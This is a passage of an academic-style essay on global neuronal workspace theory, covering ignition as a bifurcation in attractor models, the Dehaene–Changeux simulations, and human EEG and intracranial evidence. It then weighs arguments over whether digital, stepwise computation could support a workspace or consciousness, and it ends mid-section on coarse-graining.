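# Continuous neural dynamics and step-by-step computation in the global workspace

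## How workspace models describe ignition over time

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory at the end of the 1980s to explain what makes a piece of information conscious. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes side by side without awareness, such as those that recognise faces or parse speech. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters the global workspace, a small-capacity store whose contents are available to all of these processes at once. A later, neural version describes this entry as an event in which activity rises suddenly, reinforces itself, and lasts for a while after the stimulus has gone. In a brain that event unfolds smoothly, since every neuron has some voltage at every instant, whereas a digital computer works in steps. The question is whether a workspace needs the smooth physical process, or whether a system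 that updates step by step, or layer by layer, can have the same dynamics when described at a coarser grain.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed the neural version, called the global neuronal workspace, from the late 1990s on. Its workspace consists of cortical neurons with long axons, which link distant areas in both directions and are most common in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) list things that people seem able to do only with conscious information, the first of which is holding on to it for any length of time. A model of the workspace therefore has to explain how a brief input can produce lasting activity.

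In this literature, ignition is the sudden, self-amplifying, all-or-none rise of activity by which a content enters the workspace. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) describe the neural conditions for it in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*. Sensory neurons must represent the content by their firing, and that firing must be strong and long enough to reach a second stage of processing in parietal and prefrontal cortex. The two stages must then excite each other until they ignite into a self-sustaining state that spans much of the brain.

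### Attractors, basins and a pool of neurons that excites itself

Workspace modellers borrow four terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. Put two bowls side by side and each has a *basin of attraction*: all the starting points from which the marble ends up in that bowl. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as an input or parameter changes. Press on the two ends of a plastic ruler and it stays straight under a light load, but past a certain load the straight shape is no longer stable and the ruler bows to one side. *Metastability* means staying near one pattern of activity for a long but limited time before moving to another. A person who looks at a line drawing of a cube sees one face in front for some seconds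 and then, with no change in the drawing, the other. (Some researchers also use the word for brain regions that coordinate only partly, with no attractor at all.)

The simplest model in which ignition happens is a single pool of neurons that excite one another:

τ dr/dt = −r + S(wr + I − θ)

The symbol r is the pool's average firing rate, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and dr/dt is how fast that rate is changing. I is the input from outside, θ is a threshold that the input has to overcome, and w is how strongly the pool excites itself. S is an S-shaped function that converts the total drive into a firing rate, close to 0 for weak drive and close to 1 for strong drive. The term −r is a leak that pulls the rate down when there is no drive to sustain it. The right-hand side is the difference between the target rate, given by S, and the current rate. The time constant τ sets how quickly the pool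 closes that gap. It would close about 63% of the gap in one τ if the target were fixed, but the target changes with r because r also appears inside S.

*What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (Heaney, 2026), a speculative paper that translates global workspace theory into quantum terms, gives equations of this form as the general pattern for workspace models. One equation governs each specialised module and another governs each workspace node. The two equations have separate time constants, and weights connect the modules and nodes in both directions. Heaney notes that ignition in such a system can be a bifurcation from a quiet state to a stable active one, and that the attractors depend on dissipation, which the leak provides.

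For example, let S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), w = 10 and θ = 6. The pool's rate stops changing when it equals its target, r = S(10r + I − 6). With no input, three rates satisfy this equation, roughly 0.003, 0.67 and 0.98. The low and high rates are attractors, and 0.67 is the boundary between their basins. A pool that starts at 0.66 falls to about 0.003, and one that starts at 0.68 rises to about 0.98.

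As the input I increases, the low attractor and the border move toward each other until they meet and disappear in a bifurcation at about 2.8, leaving only the high state. If the input then decreases, the high state persists until I drops to about −0.8, so a pool that a stimulus has ignited stays ignited after the stimulus ends and I returns to zero. The stimulus must also last long enough for the activity to climb past 0.67, which takes about 2.3 time constants with an input of 4. If the input ends sooner, the activity dies away. All of this comes from the feedback term wr. With this particular S, a weight of 4 or less gives the pool only one resting rate for each input, and its activity follows the stimulus up and down without igniting.

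The single pool has no way to stop. So far, it is also only an equation. To simulate it, a digital computer replaces the smooth curve with a series of discrete steps, and the size of those steps relative to τ affects how closely the computed rates follow the equation.

### The simulations of 1998, 2003 and 2005

Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, sort their group's simulations into two kinds. "Type 1" models cover a whole task, with abstract units and little physiology. "Type 2" models include spiking neurons, receptor types and cortical layers, but cover only a fragment of the workspace. The two types also treat time differently. Changeux and Dehaene used the coarser Type 1 models partly out of necessity. They report that they could not build a useful model of tasks such as card sorting at the level of spiking neurons, and the coarser models let them simulate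 the longer periods that learning takes.

The abstract models came first. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulated the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Naming the ink takes effort because reading the word is automatic. The network had four input units for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken names, with stronger links from words to names than from colours to names. The workspace units sat above these, with patchy random connections down to them and excitatory connections among themselves. Each unit stood for about a hundred neurons.

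Every unit has an activity between 0 and 1. For inhibitory units, this is S_i = sigmoid(Σ w_ij S_j), an S-shaped function of the summed activities of the units that connect to unit i, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. Excitatory units use a variant, S_i = sigmoid(S_asc × F(S_desc)), which separates the ascending input S_asc from the descending input S_desc. The function F rises from 0 for strongly negative descending input to 1 for none and 2 for strongly positive input. A signal from the workspace can therefore silence a lower unit's ascending input or up to double it, which is how the model implements attention.

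Neither rule contains a derivative or a time constant, so there is no differential equation to integrate. Each update computes a unit's new activity directly from the activity of the others, as if the pool in the earlier equation reached its target in a single step. The paper gives no duration in milliseconds for an update. Other quantities change more slowly, once per response. A vigilance signal V, which boosts all workspace units, loses a tenth of its value after a correct response and moves halfway to 1 after an error. If V is 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and it takes about ten correct responses to return to 0.2. An error also halves a short-term multiplier on the excitatory connections between workspace units that are both active, which weakens the activity pattern that has just failed.

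These rules were enough to make workspace activity start suddenly. The network did the two easy tasks, naming a colour alone and reading a word, without the workspace. When Dehaene and colleagues switched it to the Stroop task without warning after trial 20, it made a run of errors, vigilance rose, and varying patterns of workspace units became active. After searching for about 30 trials, it settled on a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. In repeated simulations with different starting connections, it always found such a pattern, after about 5 to 50 trials. With practice, the direct links took over and the workspace became inactive again. Although the network ran in discrete time steps, its active pattern could also behave like an attractor, sustaining itself for some time after the input units went off because workspace and lower units excited each other.

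In 2003 Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux moved to spiking neurons to model the attentional blink, in which people who have just seen one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second one that comes a few hundred milliseconds later. In the simulation the two targets drive competing groups of neurons. When the first group ignites, it inhibits the second, so the second target triggers early sensory activity that is not sustained at higher levels. The model predicted that people would either see the second target or miss it, with little in between. Sergent (2005), a doctoral thesis titled *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, reprints the model alongside behavioural experiments on this prediction, and the title of the paper reporting them includes the phrase "all-or-none bifurcation". The neurons in the 2003 model changed over time according to differential equations with no random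 element.

The 2005 model extended the same architecture to activity that arises without any stimulus, and its authors documented it most fully. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, gave each neuron a membrane voltage V that obeys

C dV/dt = −g_leak (V − V_rest) − (synaptic and other currents)

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, g_leak the ease with which charge escapes, and V_rest the voltage to which an undisturbed neuron settles. The ratio C/g_leak is the time constant, 10 milliseconds. When V passes −48 millivolts the neuron emits a spike, drops to −80 and is out of action for 4 milliseconds. A column of 120 such neurons, 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory, mimics three layers of cortex and a piece of thalamus, the relay station below it. The full network has four levels with two columns at each, one column for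 each of two possible stimuli, which makes 960 neurons.

Signals travel up this hierarchy faster than they travel down. Upward signals take 3 milliseconds and act through AMPA receptors, whose effect decays with a time constant of 2.4 milliseconds. Downward signals take 8 milliseconds or more, depending on distance, and act through NMDA receptors, whose effect decays with a time constant of 40 milliseconds. A burst of input therefore moves quickly up through the levels, and the slower feedback arrives while the lower levels are still active and can add to their activity.

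Isolated columns fired only while the stimulus lasted and did not ignite. The connected network, much like the single pool, had a critical stimulus duration, beyond which activity reverberated for 200 to 300 milliseconds. This threshold depended on a current that represented the brainstem's arousing influence. At high arousal, 5 milliseconds of stimulation could be enough, compared with 15 at a middling level and more than 30 at a lower one. Below that level, no stimulus caused ignition. Cutting the downward connections abolished ignition at every duration, which is good evidence that the feedback loop causes it, at least in the model.

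Unlike the single pool, the network could also stop its own activity. Each spike adds a little to a current that makes the neuron harder to fire, and this current fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. As the neurons keep firing, the current builds up until it outweighs their mutual excitation. When Dehaene and Changeux removed the current, ignited activity continued more or less indefinitely. With the current, the ignited state is metastable. They consider its roughly fixed duration a general feature of such networks, though the specific figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on their choice of parameters.

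Close to threshold, the same stimulus sometimes caused ignition and sometimes did not. In 100 runs with an identical 15-millisecond input, most showed the first, upward wave of firing, but the second wave, which depends on feedback, was either strong and long or missing. The average traces of ignited and failed runs were almost the same until about 110 milliseconds and then separated sharply. The equations were deterministic, and the runs differed only in the network's own ongoing rhythm when the stimulus arrived. Ignition was more likely if the first spikes reached the lowest cortical area while its neurons were already close to firing.

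At high arousal, the network ignited without a stimulus. These spontaneous episodes began at the top level and spread downward, and at the highest arousal they followed one another in a steady stream. During an episode, a new stimulus produced only a brief upward wave, which Dehaene and Changeux relate to inattentional blindness, the failure of people absorbed in a task to notice something in plain view. Their model has two bifurcations. The first, a Hopf bifurcation, corresponds to waking up. As arousal rises past a sharp threshold, rhythmic activity at around 30 to 35 cycles per second appears and grows smoothly from zero in strength. The second is ignition, which corresponds to a content becoming conscious. Firing rates and synchrony then jump together to higher values.

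Time in these equations is continuous, but the program that solved them advanced in steps. The Methods section refers to "each time step" without giving its length or the method of integration, either for this model or for its 2003 predecessor. The fastest process in the equations, the onset of the AMPA current, has a time constant of half a millisecond, so capturing it would presumably require shorter steps than that. In one version of the model, the neurons have no built-in rhythm, and noise comes from redrawing each neuron's spike threshold at random at every step. Shorter steps would therefore mean more draws per millisecond and a different kind of noise. Dehaene and Changeux found much the same global behaviour with this version as with the deterministic one. Because the computation was digital, they could also do an experiment that would be impossible on a brain. After finding a moment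 of spontaneous ignition, they restarted the program from the same initial state and replayed it exactly, except for a competing stimulus added at various moments.

### The time course in recordings from people

The simulations predict an early sweep of activity that grows with the strength of the stimulus. Activity on seen and unseen trials then diverges, and is sustained only on seen trials. In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, a lecture from the 2025–26 Collège de France course, Dehaene still presents this as the theory's central prediction, with upward activation that increases steadily with the stimulus and a late ignition that is all-or-none.

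Recordings from inside the skull fit the general outline. Gaillard and colleagues flashed words for 29 milliseconds at ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. In one condition, a pattern immediately followed the word and masked it, so the patients could not see it and could only guess at its meaning. Up to about 200 milliseconds, the responses to masked and visible words looked much alike at the back of the brain. After that, the response to masked words faded while the response to visible words spread. Averaged over all electrodes, the effect lasted 60 milliseconds for masked words and 378 for visible ones. In the frontal lobe, about 32% of electrodes responded to masked words and 95% to visible ones, although there were only 19 electrodes there and much of the prefrontal cortex was not sampled. The researchers acknowledge that the mask degrades the visual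 signal itself, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with consciousness.

A cleaner test keeps the stimulus the same and lets perception vary. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) did this with spoken vowels in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*. Twenty people heard the vowels in continuous noise, at several levels of loudness relative to the noise, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In an active session, they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was on a continuous scale. In a passive session, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks. The passive session matters because brain activity that accompanies a report may come from deciding and answering rather than from hearing.

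The experiment compared three models of how brain activity depends on the strength of a sound. In the first, activity rises in proportion to the sound's strength. In the second, it rises along a curve that is steep around the threshold of hearing, but the responses at each strength still form a single cluster. In the third, a bifurcation, each sound either leaves activity at its baseline or lifts it into a separate high mode. Average activity doesn't distinguish the second model from the third, because a mixture of high and low trials also produces a steep rise in the mean, but variability from trial to trial does. If a sound lifts activity into the high mode on a fraction p of trials, the two modes lie a distance d apart, and responses scatter around each mode with variance σ², then the variance over all trials is σ² + p(1 − p)d², which is greatest when p is one half. With modes four standard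 deviations apart, the overall standard deviation is 2.2σ at the threshold of hearing and about 1.3σ for a sound that reaches the high mode on one trial in twenty. A bifurcation therefore predicts that variability peaks at threshold and is lower on either side.

Sergent and colleagues found that variability in the brain response peaked at threshold, but only from 200 to 250 milliseconds onward. Threshold was where the vowel was 7 to 9 decibels weaker than the noise. Before about 200 milliseconds, variability was flat or rose slightly with the strength of the sound, even though the mean response was already rising along a curve from around 150 milliseconds. Each person's profile of neural variability was unrelated to the profile of their audibility ratings in the windows before 200 milliseconds. A relation appeared between 200 and 250 milliseconds (t(19) = 3.06, p = 0.010) and grew stronger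 afterwards, with t above 4.1 in every later window. Near threshold, the ratings fell into two clusters, one at around 0% audibility and one above 50%, and the variability of the ratings peaked there in all twenty participants.

The bifurcation model fitted single trials better than its rivals for activity later than 250 to 300 milliseconds. The bifurcation also appeared in the passive sessions, when people had no task involving the sounds. In these sessions, the late activity predicted people's answers when the experimenters interrupted them at random moments to ask what had been on their minds. This activity came from the same sources as in the active session, except for some frontal areas with executive functions, which suggests that part of the frontal activity in earlier studies was related to the task.

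This is strong evidence against a purely graded transition, but weaker evidence for any particular mechanism. It is more general than the earlier work, which relied mostly on vision and on reports. An attractor network would produce two clusters of late responses, but so could a system that updated every 20 milliseconds, and the statistics do not show what keeps the clusters apart. The timing also does not match, because the two kinds of trial in the 2005 simulation separated at about 110 milliseconds, less than half the latency in people. Perhaps a chain of only four areas, with delays and weights that the modellers chose, could not be expected to match the human latency.

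In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann and colleagues modeled many areas of the macaque cortex using anatomical measurements of the connections between them. Earlier simulations had assumed a simple hierarchy of four areas. When they simulated the detection of a faint stimulus, ignition emerged through a bifurcation in a network of association areas. Fast AMPA receptors drove the signal forward, and slow NMDA receptors in the feedback pathways shaped and sustained the ignited state. Surprisingly, the model implied that sensory areas should have more NMDA receptors relative to AMPA receptors than association areas do, and measurements of receptor density in brain tissue agreed. The model adds to the account of timing by showing that the difference between fast and slow receptors matters at the scale of the cortex. A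 stepwise system with the same dynamics would need to preserve this relation between a fast forward sweep and a slow feedback loop.

### Three things that "continuous" can mean

Discussions of whether a computer could have a workspace often depend on what "continuous" means. In one sense, the word describes time. A description is in continuous time if the state has a value at every instant, as the membrane voltage does in the 2005 equations. It is in discrete time if the state exists only at successive steps, each computed from the one before, as in the Stroop model of 1998.

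"Continuous" and "discrete" can also describe the values a variable takes, independently of time. A thermometer read once a day gives temperatures that can take any value, but only at separate moments. The Stroop network is similar, because its time is stepwise but its activities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (Even its inhibitory units are graded, although they are called "McCulloch–Pitts" units after a 1943 model whose neurons were simply on or off.) In the 2005 network, a neuron either emits a spike or does not, but the equations allow the spike to occur at any moment, much as a light switch with two positions can be flipped at any instant. All-or-none ignition is a separate property. In the single pool, r passes smoothly through every rate between 0.003 and 0.98, and only its final level is all-or-none. Evidence that conscious access is all-or-none is therefore not evidence that the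 brain's variables are discrete or that its time must be continuous.

The last meaning concerns physical processes, and it is where philosophers and modellers are most likely to misunderstand each other. In a living neuron, charge leaks through the membrane with a time constant of some milliseconds, and the voltage in the equation is a physical quantity in the cell. In the 2005 program, a number in a computer's memory stands for that voltage. Ten milliseconds of simulated time may take a second or a tiny fraction of one, depending on the machine, and nothing in the chip has a threshold of −48 millivolts. One can say that such a program only represents ignition, much as a simulated storm produces no rain. One can also say that the stored numbers causally affect one another, amplify small differences and settle into one of two lasting patterns, and that this is all it means to have the dynamics.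 An electronic circuit whose own voltages obeyed the pool equation would be a clearer case, because it would have the dynamics in continuous time without being a neuron.

In the lecture, Dehaene describes consciousness as "a computational property associated with a certain type of information processing". On that view machines could have it, although he adds that current machines lack both the global sharing of information and the self-monitoring that it would require. *Apophatic science*, an article on what computer models can explain about consciousness, also attributes to Dehaene the inference that the Stroop model is itself conscious because it implements the theory. But the sentence quoted in support only identifies which representation in a workspace Dehaene calls conscious. In 1998, Dehaene and colleagues had described their program as limited to the features of effortful tasks and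 not meant to describe a conscious workspace exhaustively. They did not build their simulation to determine whether a few dozen numbers that update in steps could have a workspace, as opposed to representing one.

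## The case that a workspace needs continuous physical time

Most researchers who think digital computers lack something because of how they handle time are talking about consciousness in general, and few discuss the workspace. If consciousness depended on metabolism, for example, the workspace could still be a correct account of how brains select and share information, and a computer could have a workspace without being conscious. An argument that the workspace itself needs continuous physical time therefore has to show that selection, ignition or sharing fails when a system works in steps.

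### Processes that cannot wait

Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studies how brains tell time. He thinks that most theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, implicitly assume brain dynamics in continuous time. In these theories, consciousness is like music, which exists only as it flows through time. He concludes that they seem to rule out sentience in AI on conventional digital computers. He asks whether a simulated neural network that someone claims is conscious would be frozen in one subjective state for a year if the computer's clock were slowed to one cycle per year. He gave an early version of his argument in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

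Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, summarise a fuller version, which comes down to three steps and a conclusion:

1. Consciousness, like life, is a process that unfolds in continuous time, and the sense that time flows depends on this.
2. A digital computer operates in discrete, simulated time, and someone can pause it without affecting the computation.
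3. Such a system therefore cannot support the continuous dynamics that conscious experience requires.

If this argument is right, current digital AI systems cannot be conscious. The argument does not imply that consciousness requires living tissue, and Buonomano leaves open that a machine with continuous-time dynamics might be conscious one day.

Dehaene and Changeux could have paused their 2005 simulation while ignited activity was still climbing, resumed it a month later, and seen it reach the same peak, but nobody can do that to a brain. If Buonomano is right, the program calculated what an ignition would do, but no ignition took place. The psychologist Marc Wittmann, quoted in Mind Matters (2024), drew a similar contrast, saying that a computer could be switched off for a hundred years in a dust-free room and then go on processing data.

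The possibility of pausing shows less than it seems to, because a continuous process can have it too. Take the single pool of neurons that excite one another, and multiply the right-hand side of its equation by a factor g:

τ dr/dt = g(t) × [−r + S(wr + I − θ)]

When g is 1 the pool runs normally, and when g is 0 its state does not change. If the input stops and restarts together with the pool, the firing rate r passes through the same values in the same order, however long the pause. The equation is still in continuous time. Engineers can stop a computer but not a brain. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) also draws this contrast, but the contrast does not follow from the difference between continuous and discrete time.

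The argument therefore depends on the first premise. The comparison with music supports part of it, since both music and ignition take time. But a drum solo is music even though it consists of separate strokes. The claim about workspace theory is also doubtful. The 1998 Stroop model had no time constants, yet its creators still called it a model of a global workspace. In a commentary on research at the AI company Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe their 2017 answer to the question of machine consciousness as "purely computational". The theory's founders may have misjudged what it implies, but they do not share the assumption that Buonomano finds in it.

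The neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion about time, starting from biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a property of living systems only, though not necessarily of all of them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he notes that for computation in Alan Turing's sense, only the order of the states matters. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he adds that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the algorithm would be the same. But living things have to keep resisting decay, so their activity is tied to physical time. Seth argues that experience is also inherently temporal: "It does not stutter from one state to another; it flows." In the Freethink essay *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops*, he describes minds as "entimed" and concludes that consciousness cannot be a matter of algorithms alone.

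Seth lists fine-grained timing among the neural functions that may lie outside Turing computation. Timing matters for ignition because the slow feedback in the 2005 model has to outlast the fast forward signal. But a program can preserve this relation. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond, the receptors' time constants of 2.4 and 40 milliseconds become 24 and 400 steps, which keeps the equations' ratio of about 17. The program doesn't preserve absolute duration, but that affects a workspace only where it has to keep pace with something outside itself.

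Engineers can also include timing in a system's specification, for example by requiring a response within a fixed time. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, point to an account of real-time computing that treats correct timing as part of the task. They sort objections to digital consciousness by force and put the objection from physical time in the weakest class. They argue that this objection calls for a richer notion of computation but does not rule out that a digital system could be conscious.

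The appeal to flow also has a gap, which Buonomano's argument shares. A brain can represent red without turning red, and perhaps it can represent time as flowing without changing at every instant. Buonomano and Seth could reply that time differs from colour because every brain process takes time, so the simplest explanation of felt flow is that the process itself flows. That hypothesis is reasonable, but introspection alone can't confirm it. *The Stream of Computation* instead interprets continuity as an unbroken chain of internal states, in which each cycle's output becomes the next cycle's input. A system that works in steps could have such a chain.

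Seth's argument rests on the premise that consciousness depends on staying alive. He says he has no conclusive argument for it, and Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Even if the premise is true, it does not show that a workspace needs continuous time. The networks in Dehaene and his colleagues' simulations of ignition had no metabolism, yet they ignited. Seth could accept that a computer has a workspace and still deny that this makes it conscious. So could Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), who argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience.

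### Fields, scales and energy

At the end of 2025 the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed biological computationalism, a position between Seth's and the standard computational one. They accept that conscious processing is a kind of computation, but think that brains compute in a way that present-day computers do not. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) reports their slogan that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". Their claim is about consciousness in general, so its consequences for ignition have to be inferred from the features they think matter.

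The first is hybrid computation. In their account on the site Research in Estonia (2026), neurons spike and synapses release transmitters as discrete events, but these events happen within changing fields of voltage and chemical concentration. The fields influence when the next event occurs, and each event alters the fields. The 2005 network has part of this structure, since its neurons' smoothly varying voltages determine when they spike, and each spike feeds the slow current that eventually ends an ignition. The network leaves out the diffusion of chemicals between cells and the electric fields that neurons share. If these contribute to ignition, a model of only spikes and synapses is missing part of the mechanism. Experimenters could test the role of the shared electric fields by weakening them in living tissue, without changing the synapses, and measuring whether the threshold for ignition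 moves.

Even then, the programmer could add the missing fields to the simulation. So Milinkovic and Aru need a further claim, which they make in Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*. They write that brains "instantiate computation in physical time", with ion flows and fields as its basic operations. If so, a program that calculates the fields would perform different operations that happen to give similar results.

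The second feature is that the brain's scales are inseparable. In a computer, engineers can describe the software without mentioning transistors. Milinkovic and Aru think no such clean line exists in a brain. The single pool of neurons assumes the opposite, since r and the input I are all that one needs to calculate how r will change. If the scales are inseparable, the true equation looks more like

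τ dr/dt = F(r, I, m)

where m stands for molecular and electrical details that the average firing rate does not determine. Two brains with identical firing rates could then respond differently to the same stimulus, one igniting and the other not. Something of the kind happened in the 2005 simulation, where the network's own rhythm decided whether a stimulus near threshold caused ignition. In that case the modellers could predict the outcome by going down one level, to the voltages of individual neurons. Milinkovic and Aru would expect a brain to offer no level at which the extra variables stop mattering.

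This is a serious objection to coarse-graining, but not to computing in steps. If m matters, a smooth equation for r alone fails as badly as a stepwise one. A stepwise model that included m might do better than either, though it could be far too large to run. Some critics go further and make a separate argument about precision, that no digital computer could follow the brain's dynamics because they are chaotic or even uncomputable.

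Milinkovic and Aru explain this organisation in terms of energy. In a passage that Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* reproduces, they describe processing across inseparable scales as "a metabolic optimisation strategy". A limited energy supply might help explain why a workspace holds so little and why ignited activity does not last. A programmer could imitate this limit with a variable that runs down during ignition and recovers afterwards, much as the slow current does in the 2005 model. Milinkovic and Aru would say that a real limit is needed, one that shapes the hardware as well as the activity. Dror and colleagues report a related condition, that a system's activity and its physical structure shape each other over time. The 1998 network did this in a small way, because each error weakened the connections between workspace units that had been active,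 but those connections were also numbers rather than physical structure.

So the argument assumes that these properties are part of what makes processing conscious, and not just how evolution happened to build it. Milinkovic and Aru support this assumption by appealing to the unity and temporal coherence of experience. Dror and colleagues reply that this does not yet establish why hybrid dynamics or metabolism should be essential, and they seem right. Milinkovic and Aru do not claim that consciousness requires biology, and would allow that a machine with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

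### Analog quantities

People often mix arguments about continuous time with arguments that the brain is analog. The philosophers Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley have argued that consciousness is analog and that digital minds might therefore experience nothing. Their argument assumes panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it already exists in the basic constituents of matter. A louder sound makes auditory neurons fire faster and also feels louder, so the physical and felt quantities rise together. If experience consists of such quantities even in basic matter, a brain that combines them directly might produce a coherent experience. A digital computer operates on digits, and its designers make sure that the exact voltage representing a digit doesn't affect the result.

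As Campero and colleagues explain Maley's view, a representation is analog if its own magnitude varies with the magnitude it stands for, so it need not be continuous. A shepherd who puts a pebble in a jar for each sheep has an analog record of the flock, because more pebbles mean more sheep, even though pebbles come only in whole numbers and go in one at a time. The numeral 12 is a digital record of the same flock, because the size of the numeral doesn't vary with the number of sheep.

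Analog representation and continuous time can therefore occur separately. An electronic circuit could store firing rates as amounts of charge and update them all at each tick of a clock. It would be analog but run in discrete time, so it might satisfy Arvan and Maley but would not satisfy Buonomano. A digital circuit can also run without a clock, with each gate responding as soon as its inputs change. Its gates share no common time steps, but it still represents quantities by digits, so it would fail Arvan and Maley's test. It is unclear whether it would satisfy Buonomano.

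The argument depends on panpsychism, or more exactly on the idea that physical magnitudes themselves carry experience. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on functional organisation has no reason to accept this idea. They can reply that numbers in a computer rise and fall with a stimulus just as firing rates do, so the computer preserves every relation between the quantities. Arvan and Maley would answer that the relations are not enough and that the quantities themselves must be physically present. Accordingly, Campero and colleagues treat the claim that analog processing is necessary as one that, if true, would rule out digital consciousness altogether.

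It fits the workspace rather poorly, however. Early sensory activity grows in step with the stimulus, but near threshold a stronger sound mainly makes ignition more likely rather than larger. The workspace might still use an analog code for the identity of a content, but the match between physical magnitude and stimulus magnitude is weakest at ignition.

### Whether a stored number can ignite

The best argument that a workspace needs continuous physical time starts from the idea that ignition is activity that amplifies and then sustains itself. It needs no premise about life or about what experience feels like. In its high state, the pool of neurons stays at a rate of about 0.98 with no input. The leak removes activity at 0.98 per time constant, mutual excitation restores it at the same rate, and nothing else sustains it. At a rate of 0.5, mutual excitation is too weak to match the leak,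 so the activity falls at about 0.23 per time constant. At every instant, the present activity causes what the activity does next.

In a conventional program, a memory cell can hold 0.5 or 0.98 equally well, and neither value tends to rise or fall. At the next update, a processor applies a formula to the stored value and saves the result, which for 0.5 is about 0.477 if the step is a tenth of a time constant. The leak is a subtraction and the excitation is an addition, and a programmer wrote both into the formula. On this view, the machine lists the values that an igniting pool would pass through, but nothing in the machine sustains itself.

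Several authors hold parts of this position. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* discusses the global neuronal workspace directly and doubts that today's digital hardware could implement, or even simulate, recurrent processing as rich as the brain's. *The Meta-Dynamic Nature of Consciousness* argues that consciousness requires the physical transitions between computational states to affect the computation, so running a clever algorithm on an ordinary computer would not be enough. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, in their article *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. They add that the computer is as real as the brain, and that the question is what causal powers its own parts have. Seth also argues that simulating a process does not create it.

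The tide table is a poor comparison, though, because changing one entry in a table leaves the others as they were. Changing a stored rate from 0.66 to 0.68 makes all the later numbers rise when they would otherwise have fallen. The stored number is a physical state of the machine that affects later states. It does so through a processor, but neurons also act on one another through intermediaries. In the 2005 model, a signal takes at least 3 milliseconds to travel between levels, and the spike has no effect on its target during that time.

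Having causes at every instant does not distinguish a brain from a computer. A defender can point out that something is always on its way in the brain, as charge moves along the axon and then transmitter crosses the gap, but a chip's voltages also change continuously within every tick. The difference is that the chip's intermediate voltages do not correspond to intermediate firing rates. Between 0.5 and 0.477, the machine passes through many physical states, none of which corresponds to a rate of 0.49. The argument therefore depends on the premise that ignition has to pass through every value in between, and nothing in workspace theory's account of selecting and sharing information explains why it should.

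The argument also combines two complaints that can come apart. Imagine a thousand electronic units, each with its own store of charge and direct wires to the others, which all update together on a clock. Each unit's charge pushes the others up or down at the next tick, with no central processor and no program that describes neurons. If the feedback is strong enough, the activity will jump to a high state and stay there. It is hard to call this a mere description of ignition, yet it happens in steps. Tononi and Koch's objection would have much less force against such a device, since they care about what the physical parts do to one another. Indeed, The Transmitter essay itself notes that integrated information theory, which they defend, is defined only for discrete systems. (Others worry that conscious states need their parts to contribute simultaneously, as Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot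 Be Smeared Across Time*, argues, but a shared clock would help with that.)

*Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), a textbook that mentions the global workspace, holds that "continuous or quasi-continuous time" is the only viable option for real-world cognitive systems, because a system's behaviour should not depend on the details of the updating procedure. By allowing quasi-continuous time, the textbook also concedes that sufficiently fine steps meet this requirement.

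The complaint that a simulation merely describes a process is harder to dismiss. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) replies that digital computers capture important features of hurricanes, including how they form, and might capture what matters for consciousness too. But it explicitly sets aside whether a simulated hurricane is wet, which is the point of the complaint. Seth identifies the disagreement better when he allows that simulating something does bring it into being if the thing is itself a computation. Ignition might be a computation, like adding up a bill, or it might not be, like a storm. If ignition matters because it makes a content available to many processes at once, a program that actually does this has what matters. If ignition matters as a particular physical process in tissue, the program lacks it, but an electronic circuit that followed the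 pool equation exactly and in continuous time might lack it too.

An experiment could partly test the claim about steps. Researchers could block a feedback pathway between two areas of an animal's cortex and carry the signal through a digital device that updates every 1, 5 or 20 milliseconds. If the animal still detected faint stimuli and the late, all-or-none activity survived at the shorter steps, that pathway would not need to be continuous. A defender could reply that the rest of the brain was still supplying the continuous process, but this would become less plausible with each further pathway researchers replaced without loss.

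## The case that step-by-step updates are enough

People who think that steps are enough claim that a brain and a stepwise machine can follow the same rules when both are described in less detail. They do not claim that a computer could copy everything that happens in a brain. *Coarse-graining* means describing a system by fewer states or moments while keeping the rules by which those states follow one another, which is harder than just leaving out detail.

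### Losing detail without losing the dynamics

Let x be the full state of a system, and let F be the rule that carries it forward by a fixed interval. In a stepwise system F is one or more updates. In a system with a differential equation, F is the result of following the equation for that long. A mapping g assigns each full state to a coarse state, usually many to one. The coarse description keeps the dynamics if some rule G, which uses only the coarse states, satisfies

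g(F(x)) = G(g(x))

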